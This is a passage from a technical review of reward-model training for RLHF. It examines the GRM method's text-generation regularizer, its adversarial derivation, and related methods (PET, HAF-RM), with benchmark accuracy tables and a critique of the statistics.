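The logistic function makes almost no difference in this example. In terms of s, the loss is log(1 + exp(βs)), and its slope is β · σ(βs). Because s is never negative, the factor σ(βs) always lies between one half and one. A 20-token answer at 1.5 nats per token already brings it to 0.95. For all but very short responses, then,

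α · L_SFT ≈ αβ · s = 0.001 · s

which is a standard summed SFT loss with a weight of 0.001. On very short answers the weight drops to about half of that.

Yang and colleagues also trained GRM with the standard loss, at two values of α. They report that this loss needs a different α because its scale differs; by the formula, the matching value should be smaller by a factor of β, or ten. The results below are accuracies in percent for gemma-2b-it on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs and on two OOD sets, HHH-Alignment (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot answers).

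| Training pairs | SFT loss | α | Approximate weight on s | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | GRM form | 0.01 | 0.001 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 400,000 | Standard | 0.001 | 0.001 | 73.3 | 80.2 | 73.6 |
| 400,000 | Standard | 0.005 | 0.005 | 72.8 | 77.6 | 72.8 |
| 40,000 | GRM form | 0.01 | 0.001 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 40,000 | Standard | 0.001 | 0.001 | 70.8 | 80.7 | 72.0 |
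| 40,000 | Standard | 0.005 | 0.005 | 69.7 | 72.4 | 72.8 |

The standard loss at α = 0.001 performs about as well as GRM's own form, as expected from the approximation, and it beats α = 0.005 in five of the six comparisons. Because the first two losses are nearly identical, the gaps between their scores give a rough estimate of the noise. With 40,000 pairs, they differ by 2 points on HHH-Alignment, a small test set of about 220 comparisons, and by 1 point on MT-Bench. The 8-point drop on HHH-Alignment at α = 0.005 is much larger than these gaps. Every model in the table beat the standard reward model on all three test sets.

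All of this assumes that log π(y_c | x) is a sum over tokens. The published formula uses the probability of the whole response, whose logarithm is a sum, but some implementations of preference losses divide by the number of tokens. Averaging would change −300 to −1.5, reduce the SFT loss to 0.77 and its contribution to the total to 0.008, and make the weight on each token several hundred times smaller. The comparison with the standard loss doesn't show which convention produced the results, because under averaging the matching α would be about 0.0005, and 0.001 would still be the closer of the two values tested. A developer who reuses α = 0.01 should check whether the code, including the released GRM code, sums or averages.

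### How large α should be

Yang and colleagues describe α as the hyperparameter with the greatest effect. They varied it for the 2-billion-parameter model and plotted accuracy on HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. Both α = 0 and a relatively large value, 0.1, gave worse OOD accuracy than the values in between. They also report GRM's OOD accuracy on these two benchmarks, so the default of 0.01 may suit the benchmarks slightly better than it would suit new data.

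The worked example helps explain why 0.1 is too large. At that value, the 200-token response contributes 3.0 to the total loss, seven times as much as the Bradley–Terry term. The backbone would then learn mostly to imitate chosen responses and only secondarily to score preferences.

At α = 0.01, the text-generation loss affects ordinary training less than its size suggests. An instruction-tuned model already predicts the text fairly well, so training cannot remove most of the 0.30. Lowering the average token loss from 1.5 to 1.3 nats would reduce the contribution only to 0.26. But if reward training damaged the backbone enough to raise the token loss to 2.5 nats, the contribution would rise to 0.50, an increase nearly half as large as the whole Bradley–Terry loss at a margin of 0.5. The term therefore acts mainly as a penalty on forgetting how to predict text.

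A summed loss also grows with response length. At the same 1.5 nats per token, a 50-token answer adds 0.075 to the weighted loss and an 800-token answer adds 1.2, so long responses constrain the backbone far more than short ones. The right α therefore depends on the typical response length, and a developer who moves from short chat replies to long reasoning traces may have to lower it.

These weights are far below those in earlier work. If both groups' code follows their formulas, even the smaller weight that Cheng and colleagues tried, 0.1, is 100 times GRM's effective weight of 0.001. The drop at higher α in GRM's own sweep is consistent with such weights being too high, though the two studies also differ in data and base models.

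### Linear and nonlinear reward heads

In GRM's default reward head, a linear layer maps the hidden state to 1,024 numbers, a ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and a second linear layer turns the result into a score. For gemma-2b-it, this head has about 2.1 million weights, compared with 2,048 for a linear head.

The standard reward models in the comparison have linear heads, so default GRM differs from them in both head and loss. Yang and colleagues also trained a linear variant, which differs only in the loss. They found that a smaller α of 0.001 worked better for this variant, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.0001 on the summed token loss. They don't explain why, but it may be because a linear head can use only a single direction in the backbone's hidden state, so the backbone has to change more and needs weaker regularization.

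On RewardBench, the linear variant usually had the higher average. These are the results with the SFT loss:

| Base model | Training pairs | Average, linear | Average, nonlinear | Reasoning, linear | Reasoning, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b-it | 400,000 | 71.5 | 70.8 | 69.3 | 65.2 |
| gemma-2b-it | 40,000 | 69.5 | 66.8 | 77.0 | 61.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 400,000 | 79.5 | 77.6 | 79.2 | 71.2 |
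| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 40,000 | 78.3 | 78.4 | 82.5 | 78.6 |

The linear head's lead comes entirely from the reasoning category. Averaged over the other three categories (chat, hard chat and safety), the nonlinear head scores 0.1 to 1.5 points higher in all four rows. The reasoning scores are also erratic. With the linear head, the smaller model did worse on reasoning after training on ten times as many pairs. The variants also differ in α, so the table is weak evidence about the effect of the head's shape alone.

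Adding another linear layer and ReLU to the reward head raised scores slightly on MT-Bench and RewardBench but lowered them on HHH-Alignment, so Yang and colleagues left this version out of their main experiments.

### Training settings and cost

Most of the experiments used LoRA. For a larger run, Yang and colleagues updated every parameter of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Setting | Main LoRA experiments | Full-parameter run |
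|---|---|---|
| Base model | gemma-2b-it or Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Preference pairs | 40,000 or 400,000 | About 700,000 |
| Passes over the data | 2 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Batch size | 16 | 512 |
| Maximum input length | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |

The LoRA corrections had rank 32, a scaling constant of 64 and a dropout rate of 0.05. The optimizer was AdamW, with a learning rate that rose over the first 3% of training and then declined along a cosine curve. All weights were in bfloat16 format.

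Yang and colleagues held back 1% of the training pairs and used the loss on them to choose the number of passes. With LoRA, this loss levelled off during the second pass and did not improve in a third. They stopped full-parameter training after one pass because it overfits more easily. LoRA itself limits how far the backbone can move, so in the main experiments the text-generation loss is applied to a model that is already partly constrained. The full-parameter run is closer to the situation that motivated the method, but it was done only once, on one model.

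Training for two passes over 40,000 pairs took about 30 GPU-hours for the 2-billion-parameter model and 94 for the 7-billion-parameter model on NVIDIA RTX A6000 cards. At the same rate, 400,000 pairs would take roughly 300 and 940 GPU-hours. Yang and colleagues give no matching times for a standard reward model, so the added computation has to be estimated. The LM head of gemma-2b-it has about 524 million weights, roughly a quarter as many as the transformer layers beneath it. Applying it only to the chosen response in each pair would add at most about an eighth to the computation. For Mistral, which has a much smaller vocabulary, the addition is closer to 1%. The main alternative in their experiments, an ensemble that combines the scores of three separately trained reward models, triples the computation needed for both training and scoring.

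## Deriving the auxiliary loss from an adversarial objective

Yang and colleagues used the adversarial objective as a second argument for GRM's text-generation losses, besides protecting pretrained features. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) and *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) had already used nearly the same objective to train policies, and both arrived at a DPO loss with an added SFT loss. Yang and colleagues applied the argument to reward models but changed its last step, which affects how much the argument can support.

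### A penalty on scores that a policy could exploit

The derivation starts from this objective:

minimize over θ: L_reward(θ) + γ · max_π J(θ, π)

J(θ, π) = E[r_θ(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here θ is the reward model's parameters, the expectation is over prompts x and responses y generated by the policy π, and γ is a positive constant. J is the quantity that PPO normally maximizes, so the second term of the objective measures the highest J that any policy could achieve under this reward model. The reward model is trained to keep that value low.

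Suppose the data for some prompt contain only one pair, in which people preferred response a to response b, and a third response c never appears. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of a and b, so c's score does not affect it. If the network happens to give c a high score, a policy can exploit the error. Under the combined objective, lowering c's score reduces the penalty and leaves the reward loss unchanged, whereas lowering a's score relative to b's would raise the reward loss. As a result, the responses that keep high scores are mainly those the data support.

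The penalty does not depend on c's true quality, so an excellent response that is missing from the data loses points just as a bad one does. Reinforcement learning researchers call this principle pessimism, which means assuming a low value when the data leave the true value uncertain.

### Solving for the best policy

The inner maximization has an exact solution. For a single prompt, J can be rearranged as

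J = Σ_y π(y | x) · [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ] = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

with

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore π*, and its value is β log Z(x). This policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the score, then divides by Z(x) so that they sum to one.

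Liu and colleagues illustrate their method with three responses, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Let a score 1 and b score 0, set β = 1, and compare two possible scores for the unseen response c:

| Score of c | Reward loss on (a, b) | β log Z | π*(a) | π*(c) | −log π*(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 1.30 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 1.10 |

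The reward loss is the same in both rows, but the penalty β log Z rises by 0.73 when c's score is inflated. The derivative of β log Z with respect to a response's score is that response's probability under π*, so in the second row more than half of the penalty's downward pressure is on c's score.

The constant β determines how rare a response can be and still contribute significantly to Z. At β = 0.1, a kind of response that the reference model generates once in a million samples contributes as much to Z as all the typical responses together if it scores only about 1.4 points higher than they do.

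### The calibration policy

The objective as first written has no minimum. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged but shifts max J by the same constant, so training could reduce the total without limit by lowering all scores equally.

Cen and colleagues remove this freedom with a calibration policy π_cal, a fixed distribution over responses under which the average reward must be zero. Yang and colleagues adopt the same device. Taking logarithms in the formula for π* gives, for every response y,

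β log Z(x) = r(x, y) − β log[ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

The left side doesn't depend on y, so the right side has the same value for every response, and one may average it over any distribution. Averaging over π_cal makes the reward term vanish:

max_π J = −β · E_cal[ log π*(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) ]

One intermediate line of the published derivation omits a factor of β, but the result is correct. The step replaces a sum over all possible responses with an average over responses that a developer can choose in advance.

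GRM's version presents the zero-average condition as a property of π_cal. The scores change throughout training, and nothing in GRM's loss keeps their average at zero. This doesn't affect the derivation, because any reward function can be shifted to satisfy the condition without changing π* or the difference between any two scores for the same prompt. Liu and colleagues avoid the condition by subtracting the average reward of a baseline policy from J, which leads to the same expression.

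### Where the DPO and SFT terms come from

Next, Yang and colleagues split the reward loss into two parts with weights 1 − α and α. In the second part they replace each score by its expression in terms of π*:

r(x, y) = β log[ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so log Z(x) cancels from the difference between their scores, and what remains is the DPO loss evaluated at π*. The full objective becomes

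(1 − α) · L_reward(θ) + α · L_DPO(π*) − γβ · E_cal[ log π*(y | x) ]

plus a term in π_ref that training cannot change. If π_cal is the distribution of chosen responses in the dataset, the last term is γβ times an ordinary SFT loss. The table above shows the equivalence: −log π*(a) rises by 0.73 between the two rows, exactly as much as β log Z. To make the chosen response probable under π*, the reward model has to lower the scores of its competitors, including those that never appear in the data.

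Up to this point the DPO term is redundant, because π* is derived from the reward and L_DPO(π*) therefore equals L_reward. Dropping the term would only reduce the weight on the reward loss from 1 to 1 − α. The adversarial penalty appears only in the SFT term. Yang and colleagues suggest that this difference in origin may explain why the SFT loss helped GRM more than the DPO loss did. They then give the two terms independent weights, and default GRM keeps only the SFT term. Its effective weight of 0.001 on the summed log-probability corresponds to γ = 0.01 in the derivation.

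Cen and colleagues call using the chosen responses for π_cal a "heuristic choice" and also consider using the reference model as the calibration policy. With the reference model, the last term becomes, up to a constant, γβ times the KL divergence from π_ref to π*, which penalizes any departure from the reference model's distribution. For GRM this would mean training the LM head on text sampled from the original model, arguably a more direct way to preserve its ability to generate text. Liu and colleagues require only that the dataset cover the baseline policy's responses, a condition that the chosen responses meet.

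### What the earlier papers prove

Both earlier papers prove results about the trained policy. Liu and colleagues start with the two optimizations in the opposite order. Their theoretical algorithm picks the policy that does best against the least favourable reward model. A reward model is less favourable the better it fits the preference data and the lower it scores the policy relative to the baseline. They prove that the true reward of the chosen policy falls short of any competing policy's by at most an amount proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of preference pairs.

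The proof assumes that the set of candidate reward models contains the true reward and isn't too complex, and that all scores lie between 0 and some maximum R. It also assumes that the data cover the competing policy, meaning that a reward model accurate on the data cannot be badly wrong about that policy's responses. The main attraction of the result is that the data need not cover every policy. The bound is very loose because it contains the factor (1 + e^R)². For R = 5 and 400,000 pairs, it exceeds 20 at the usual confidence levels, although the true gap cannot exceed 5. The theorem therefore shows how the error shrinks but doesn't usefully estimate its size.

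To get a practical loss, Liu and colleagues have to swap the order of the two optimizations so that the reward model is chosen first, as in GRM's derivation. They prove that the swap changes nothing if the set of reward models meets a further condition. This condition holds if the set is convex, meaning that the average of any two members is also a member. The resulting method, regularized preference optimization (RPO), adds an SFT loss on chosen responses to DPO. In tests on two models of about 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to plain DPO's in 56% and 54% of comparisons. With 150 prompts per model, the standard error is about 4 points, so these results show at most a small gain.

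Cen and colleagues prove a similar 1/√N result for a narrower class, in which the reward is a linear function of fixed features. They also assume bounded weights and, like Liu and colleagues, adequate data coverage. In this setting the reward model and the policy form a saddle point, meaning that neither can improve its side of the objective by changing alone. A reward head on a frozen backbone fits this linear class. But GRM trains the backbone, so its features change, and the theorem does not cover the feature distortion that GRM is supposed to prevent.

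The same paper also covers online training, where new preference data arrive as the policy improves. In that setting, the added term has the opposite sign, so training pushes the policy away from the calibration distribution to make it explore responses whose value is uncertain. The SFT term therefore applies to training on a fixed dataset, which is how developers usually train a reward model.

The convexity condition is a serious limitation. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that a class of neural networks is generally not convex, and they construct a case in which DPO with an SFT loss fails for that reason. Their example has a safe response with a middling reward and two rare responses, one excellent and one worthless. The class contains only two reward functions, which disagree about which rare response is the excellent one. The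 example makes the rare responses rarer as the number of pairs in the dataset grows, so a dataset of any size has at least a 6% chance of including neither. When both are missing, the two reward functions fit the data equally well and incur the same penalty, so the method may return the wrong one and produce a policy that does worse than always giving the safe response.

The algorithm in its original order avoids this mistake because it searches for a policy that does well under both reward functions, and so chooses the safe response. A convex class would also help, because it would contain the average of the two functions, which gives both rare responses a middling score and has a lower penalty than either function. The example is artificial, and real networks may behave better. But Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee does not extend to neural reward models in general, even when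 a developer applies the SFT loss exactly as derived.

### From the derived policy to a separate head

In the derivation, the reward model and the reference model completely determine π*, so the only way to reduce the SFT loss is to change the scores. GRM departs from the derivation by replacing π* with the probabilities from its LM head, which has its own weights.

In the three-response example, when c has a score of 3, the derived SFT loss on a is 1.10 and its gradient lowers c's score. But if an LM head assigns a probability of 0.9 to a, GRM's SFT loss on a is about 0.11, whatever score the reward head assigns to c. This loss gives the reward head's weights no gradient, so it can affect c's score only through the backbone, and the derivation doesn't determine whether that score will go up or down.

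The formal guarantees don't carry over after the substitution, because the bounds of Liu and colleagues and Cen and colleagues apply to the policy that the reward defines, and GRM's LM head is a different policy. Even without the substitution, the bounds would limit only how much reward a policy loses, whereas the main question about GRM is how often a reward model ranks unfamiliar pairs correctly. Yang and colleagues describe the step as a relaxation and argue that the shared parameters capture some of the correlation between reward and policy. That hypothesis is reasonable, but it relies on the same idea as the feature-preservation argument, that training one head benefits the other through the backbone. The adversarial derivation therefore adds a reason to try SFT and DPO losses in particular, but little independent reason to expect them to work.

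A developer could keep the exact link between the reward and the text probabilities by discarding the reward head and scoring responses as DPO does. The SFT loss would then act directly on the reward. However, Razin and colleagues found that models scored this way tend to generalize worse than models with a reward head, even with the same data, loss and starting model. GRM keeps the reward head and so gives up the exact link.

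### Positive regularization

The opposite route is to keep the reward head and remove the policy. Writing π* in terms of the reward turns the derived objective into

L_reward(θ) − γ · E[ r(x, y_c) ] + γβ · E[ log Z(x) ]

The second term raises the scores of chosen responses, and the third lowers scores in general, most strongly for the responses that π* favours. This version needs no LM head and follows the derivation, but Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. A developer could estimate Z(x) from samples of the reference model's output, although at a small β the estimate may depend on very rare, high-scoring responses. Finding a one-in-a-million response this way takes about a million samples per prompt.

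Yang and colleagues therefore dropped log Z. The remaining term, −γ · E[r(x, y_c)], has no lower limit and can easily dominate the reward loss, so they replaced it with a more stable one:

L_reward(θ) − γ · E[ log σ( r(x, y_c) ) ]

They call this positive regularization and compare it with a standard reward model and GRM, using gemma-2b-it as the base model throughout. The figures are accuracies in percent, and GRM's RewardBench scores come from its linear variant.

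| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Standard reward model | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 68.2 |
| 400,000 | Positive regularization | 71.7 | 75.0 | 70.7 | 69.8 |
| 400,000 | GRM with SFT loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 | 71.5 |
| 40,000 | Standard reward model | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
| 40,000 | Positive regularization | 69.5 | 70.0 | 69.6 | 63.2 |
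| 40,000 | GRM with SFT loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 69.5 |

With 400,000 pairs, positive regularization gained 1.6 points on both HHH-Alignment and RewardBench but lost about half a point on each of the other two sets. With 40,000 pairs, it gained slightly on two sets and lost on the other two. The HHH-Alignment gain is three or four of that set's roughly 220 comparisons, so it could easily be noise. GRM scored higher on every test at both data sizes, by 8.7 points on HHH-Alignment with the smaller dataset.

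Yang and colleagues conclude that GRM is more effective than an alternative with a similar derivation. Omitting log Z weakens that comparison, because log Z is the only part of the objective that involves responses outside the dataset, and without it there is no adversary. The added term, −log σ(r(x, y_c)), is the Bradley–Terry loss for a chosen response against an imaginary rejected response whose score is fixed at zero. The model can reduce it by raising all scores together, which leaves every ranking unchanged. The experiment shows that rewarding high scores on chosen responses does not reproduce GRM's gains, but it does not test GRM against the objective that motivated it.

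### Keeping the adversary without an LM head

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang et al., 2025) trains a reward model against an actual adversary. Its method, PET, fine-tunes an ordinary trained reward model. At each step, PET uses the current reward model to select the best of n responses from a fixed language model, usually with n = 64. It then lowers the selected response's score relative to a reference response, while the Bradley–Terry loss keeps the reward model consistent with the preference data. Because the selected response stands in for π*, PET needs neither Z nor an LM head. It also uses no KL penalty.

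They tested PET on summarization with 1-billion-parameter models, using a larger language model to judge the results against human-written summaries. When PPO ran without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model won 7.2% of comparisons, while the policy trained on the PET model won 40.8%. With a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model reached 40.2%, about the same as PET's best result. On this task, then, adversarial training mostly served the same purpose as the KL penalty. In best-of-64 selection, which has no KL penalty, PET raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%.

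These results suggest that the adversarial objective can make a reward model harder to exploit when the penalty applies directly to the scores. They do not apply to GRM, because its added loss is not computed on the highest-scoring responses. Xu and colleagues also evaluated their reward models by the policies trained with them, so their experiments do not show whether a direct adversarial penalty improves accuracy on unfamiliar preference pairs.

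## Measured accuracy on unfamiliar preference data

The theory behind GRM gives little independent reason to expect more accurate scores, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental. Yang and colleagues ran the largest set of experiments, training reward models from gemma-2b-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct on 400,000 or 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. They measured in-distribution accuracy on 8,000 held-out pairs and out-of-distribution accuracy on HHH-Alignment, MT-Bench and RewardBench.

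### GRM and other remedies for overfitting

The comparison includes a plain reward model, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss alone, and three common remedies for overfitting. The margin method subtracts an amount m from the score difference inside the loss, giving −log σ(r_c − r_r − m), where m comes from the dataset's own ratings of the two responses. Label smoothing assigns a 10% probability to the wrong label. The ensemble averages the scores of three plain models that started from different random seeds. These are the accuracies in percent for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model:

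| Method | Unified-Feedback, 400,000 pairs | HHH-Alignment, 400,000 | MT-Bench, 400,000 | Unified-Feedback, 40,000 pairs | HHH-Alignment, 40,000 | MT-Bench, 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Margin | 72.0 | 75.0 | 72.6 | 69.6 | 69.8 | 71.0 |
| Label smoothing | 71.5 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 68.5 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| Ensemble of three | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
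| GRM, DPO loss | 73.8 | 79.2 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| GRM, DPO without reference | 73.9 | 79.7 | 73.0 | 71.4 | 76.6 | 72.1 |
| GRM, SFT loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

All three versions of GRM beat the plain model on every test at both data sizes. The default version, which uses the SFT loss, was more accurate on both out-of-distribution sets after training on 40,000 pairs than the plain model was after training on 400,000. On Unified-Feedback, the plain model trained on 400,000 pairs was slightly more accurate, at 72.1% against 71.5%.

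The largest gains are on HHH-Alignment, which is also the smallest test. With about 220 comparisons, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 3 points. The standard error of the difference between two models depends on how often their choices differ, and is also about 3 points if they differ on a fifth of the pairs. On that assumption, GRM's gains of 6.4 points with the larger dataset and 8.4 with the smaller one are roughly two and three standard errors, so they are probably real, but their size is uncertain. The three GRM versions have similar accuracy with 400,000 training pairs, which slightly strengthens the evidence, but they share the same test pairs, so chance in the selection of those pairs could affect all three similarly.

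By the same calculation, a difference on the 8,000 Unified-Feedback pairs has a standard error of about half a point. The 2.7-point gain there with 40,000 training pairs is therefore the most statistically reliable result in the table. That gain is in-distribution, so when training data are scarce, the text-generation loss seems to reduce overfitting in general as well as help with unfamiliar text.

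GRM did not win every comparison. With 400,000 pairs, the ensemble scored 73.7% on MT-Bench, ahead of every GRM version. With 40,000, the ensemble beat the DPO version of GRM on HHH-Alignment, and label smoothing beat that version on MT-Bench. These gaps amount to ties because they are all under a point, and two nearly identical SFT losses that Yang and colleagues compared differed by a full point on MT-Bench. Still, the results contradict the claim that every form of GRM consistently outperforms the alternatives. The default version loses only the 400,000-pair comparison on MT-Bench, and it requires training one model instead of the ensemble's three.

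Default GRM also has a different reward head from the plain models, so the table alone can't show how much of the gain comes from the added loss. The lower OOD accuracy at α = 0 is partial evidence that the added loss helps, since that setting removes the text-generation loss but presumably keeps the nonlinear head. The RewardBench experiments separate the two changes more directly because they include GRM with a linear head.

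### Large and small gains on RewardBench

RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs in four categories, and its headline score is the average of the category accuracies.

| Method | Gemma 2B, 400,000 pairs | Gemma 2B, 40,000 | Mistral 7B, 400,000 | Mistral 7B, 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 68.2 | 64.5 | 76.3 | 68.2 |
| Margin | 70.2 | 66.1 | 74.5 | 62.8 |
| Label smoothing | 70.6 | 61.1 | 76.3 | 72.1 |
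| Ensemble of three | 71.0 | 65.2 | 76.6 | 69.3 |
| GRM, SFT, linear head | 71.5 | 69.5 | 79.5 | 78.3 |
| GRM, SFT, nonlinear head | 70.8 | 66.8 | 77.6 | 78.4 |
| GRM, DPO without reference, linear head | 70.2 | 61.7 | 78.3 | 77.8 |
| GRM, DPO without reference, nonlinear head | 70.2 | 66.6 | 78.0 | 78.6 |

The most striking result is for Mistral with 40,000 pairs, where the linear version of GRM raised the average from 68.2% to 78.3%. All four GRM versions gained about 10 points in this setting, so the shape of the head and the choice of text-generation loss made little difference. With 400,000 pairs, Mistral gained 3.2 points with the linear head and 1.3 with the default one.

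The results are less favourable for the Gemma model. With 400,000 pairs, the ensemble beat three of the four GRM versions and scored half a point below the fourth. With 40,000 pairs, the linear GRM version with the reference-free DPO loss scored 2.8 points below the plain model. It did slightly better on hard chat and safety, but its reasoning accuracy was 51.2%, close to guessing, compared with 64.8% for the plain model.

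Reasoning also accounts for much of the gain. In the Mistral experiment with 40,000 pairs, the linear SFT version gained 24.6 points on reasoning, which accounts for about 6 of the 10 points gained in the average score. With 400,000 pairs, reasoning accounts for three-quarters of the gain. But reasoning scores vary widely for reasons unrelated to GRM. Among the comparison methods in the 40,000-pair experiment, reasoning accuracy was 57.9% for the plain model, 43.6% with a margin and 79.7% with label smoothing.

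The label-smoothing result may be mostly noise. As printed, the formula for that loss applies both terms to the same probability, which reduces it to 0.8 times the plain Bradley–Terry loss. The AdamW optimizer largely cancels this change of scale. If the code matches the formula, label smoothing was in effect a second run of the plain model, and the two runs differed by 22 points on reasoning. The formula may equally be a misprint. Yang and colleagues report one score per method and no spread across random seeds, so their tables are not enough to tell whether the result is noise.

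Without the reasoning category, the linear SFT version's average gain for Mistral with 40,000 pairs is still a substantial 5.2 points across the other three categories. The most consistent evidence comes from hard chat, where the wrong answer is often the more attractive one. All 16 GRM models in the table beat the corresponding plain model there, by a modest 0.9 to 4.6 points. The Gemma models still scored below 50% in this category, so they preferred the wrong answer more often than the right one.

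The benefit may also depend on the base model. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, adding an SFT loss raised the larger Llama model's RewardBench score but lowered the smaller one's.

### The 8-billion-parameter model and its retest

Yang and colleagues trained a GRM with full-parameter fine-tuning on about 700,000 preference pairs. They compared it with FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, a released reward model with the same base model and training data. Both models have 8 billion parameters.

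| Model | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 84.7 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| GRM | 87.0 | 98.6 | 67.8 | 89.4 | 92.3 |

GRM also scored higher than two versions of GPT-4 used as judges, which reached 85.9% and 85.1%. The 2.3-point gain over FsfairX again comes mostly from reasoning. Yang and colleagues did not train a plain model for this comparison, so any difference in training settings would also affect the gap. Scores for released models can also shift. For example, Starling-RM-34B averages 84.0% in one of their tables and 82.7% in another.

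*RM-Bench* (2024), an independent benchmark, later compared what appear to be the same two models. It measures whether a reward model judges content or presentation. It includes each chosen and each rejected response in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points), so each prompt yields nine comparisons. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons, both answers have the same style in the normal ones, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the hard ones. One of the models tested, GRM-llama3-8B-sftreg, appears from its name to be the 8-billion-parameter GRM with SFT regularization.

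| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 | 67.0 |
| GRM-llama3-8B-sftreg | 83.5 | 72.7 | 48.6 | 68.2 |

The overall gain is only 1.2 points. GRM did worse when style favored the right answer and better when style favored the wrong one, as one would expect from a model that relies less on length and formatting. Hard accuracy rose in every domain, by about 7 points in mathematics and code and by less than 4 in chat. Askell and colleagues had guessed in 2021 that a language-modeling loss discourages reliance on such cues, and this is some of the most direct evidence for their guess, though it comes from a single pair of models. The remaining bias is large, since GRM picked the right answer in only 22% of the hard chat comparisons.

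Further training may weaken this effect. *RM-Bench* also tested GRM-Llama3-8B-rewardmodel-ft, whose name suggests that its developers fine-tuned it on more preference data. Its easy accuracy was 86.2% and its hard accuracy 45.1%, much closer to FsfairX's.

### HAF-RM: a DPO loss on the retained head

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *HAF-RM*, developed a similar two-headed model for a different reason. They argued that a single score per response gives the backbone too little supervision, so they kept the LM head to provide a training signal at every token. Their hybrid alignment framework (HAF) adds a DPO loss on that head to the Bradley–Terry loss:

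L_HAF = L_reward + 0.2 · L_DPO

HAF weights its DPO loss, relative to the reward loss, about 20 times as heavily as GRM weights its text-generation loss. The DPO loss also teaches preferences directly, so HAF tests the combined effect of extra preference learning and protection against forgetting.

The method comes with two mathematical claims, but neither gives much reason to expect better scores. The first is that joint training achieves a lower DPO loss than fitting a new LM head to a backbone trained only on rewards, which is unsurprising, since joint training minimizes the DPO loss and reward training does not. By the same reasoning, a fully optimized model trained only on rewards has a reward loss on the training data at least as low as the joint model's, so any gain in accuracy has to come from better generalization or easier training. The second claim, that the joint model's hidden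 states lie closer to ideal ones, holds only if an unmeasured gap between two losses is large enough to outweigh several error terms.

Liu, Shen and colleagues trained separate models on five datasets: the helpful and harmless parts of Anthropic's dialogue data, Beaver Safe, Alpaca Human Pref and Chatbot Arena. Each contains between about 8,700 and 47,600 training pairs. For backbones, they used Phi-2, updating all 2.7 billion parameters, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, which they trained with LoRA. They compared their method with a plain reward model and a model trained with DPO alone, which takes its scores from token probabilities.

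The table gives average accuracy on held-out pairs from each training dataset, in percent:

| Backbone | Plain | DPO alone | HAF | HAF's gain over plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 69.5 | 68.6 | 74.1 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B base | 67.1 | 69.8 | 71.8 | 4.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 73.2 | 75.9 | 76.5 | 3.4 |

HAF beat the plain model in 13 of the 15 combinations of backbone and dataset. Its gains were 7 to 8 points on Beaver Safe for all three backbones, but stayed below one point on the harmless dialogue data. DPO alone beat HAF on Beaver Safe by 4 to 6 points. For the instruction-tuned Mistral, HAF's average lead over DPO was only 0.6 points, so much of HAF's in-distribution advantage with that backbone may come from the preference learning that DPO provides.

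### How well HAF transfers to other data

To test transfer, Liu, Shen and colleagues divided the datasets into a chat group and a safety group. They trained on one dataset and tested on the others in its group, then on RewardBench pairs on related topics. For Phi-2 on RewardBench, the average gain over the plain model is 1.67 points. Their table lists it as 8.35, which is the sum of the five gains. The other averages in the table are computed correctly, but a few extreme results dominate the two for Mistral on RewardBench, as the medians below show.

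| Backbone | Average gain, related datasets | Average gain, RewardBench | Median gain, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Mistral 7B base | 0.9 | 6.8 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 2.3 | 7.8 | 2.7 |

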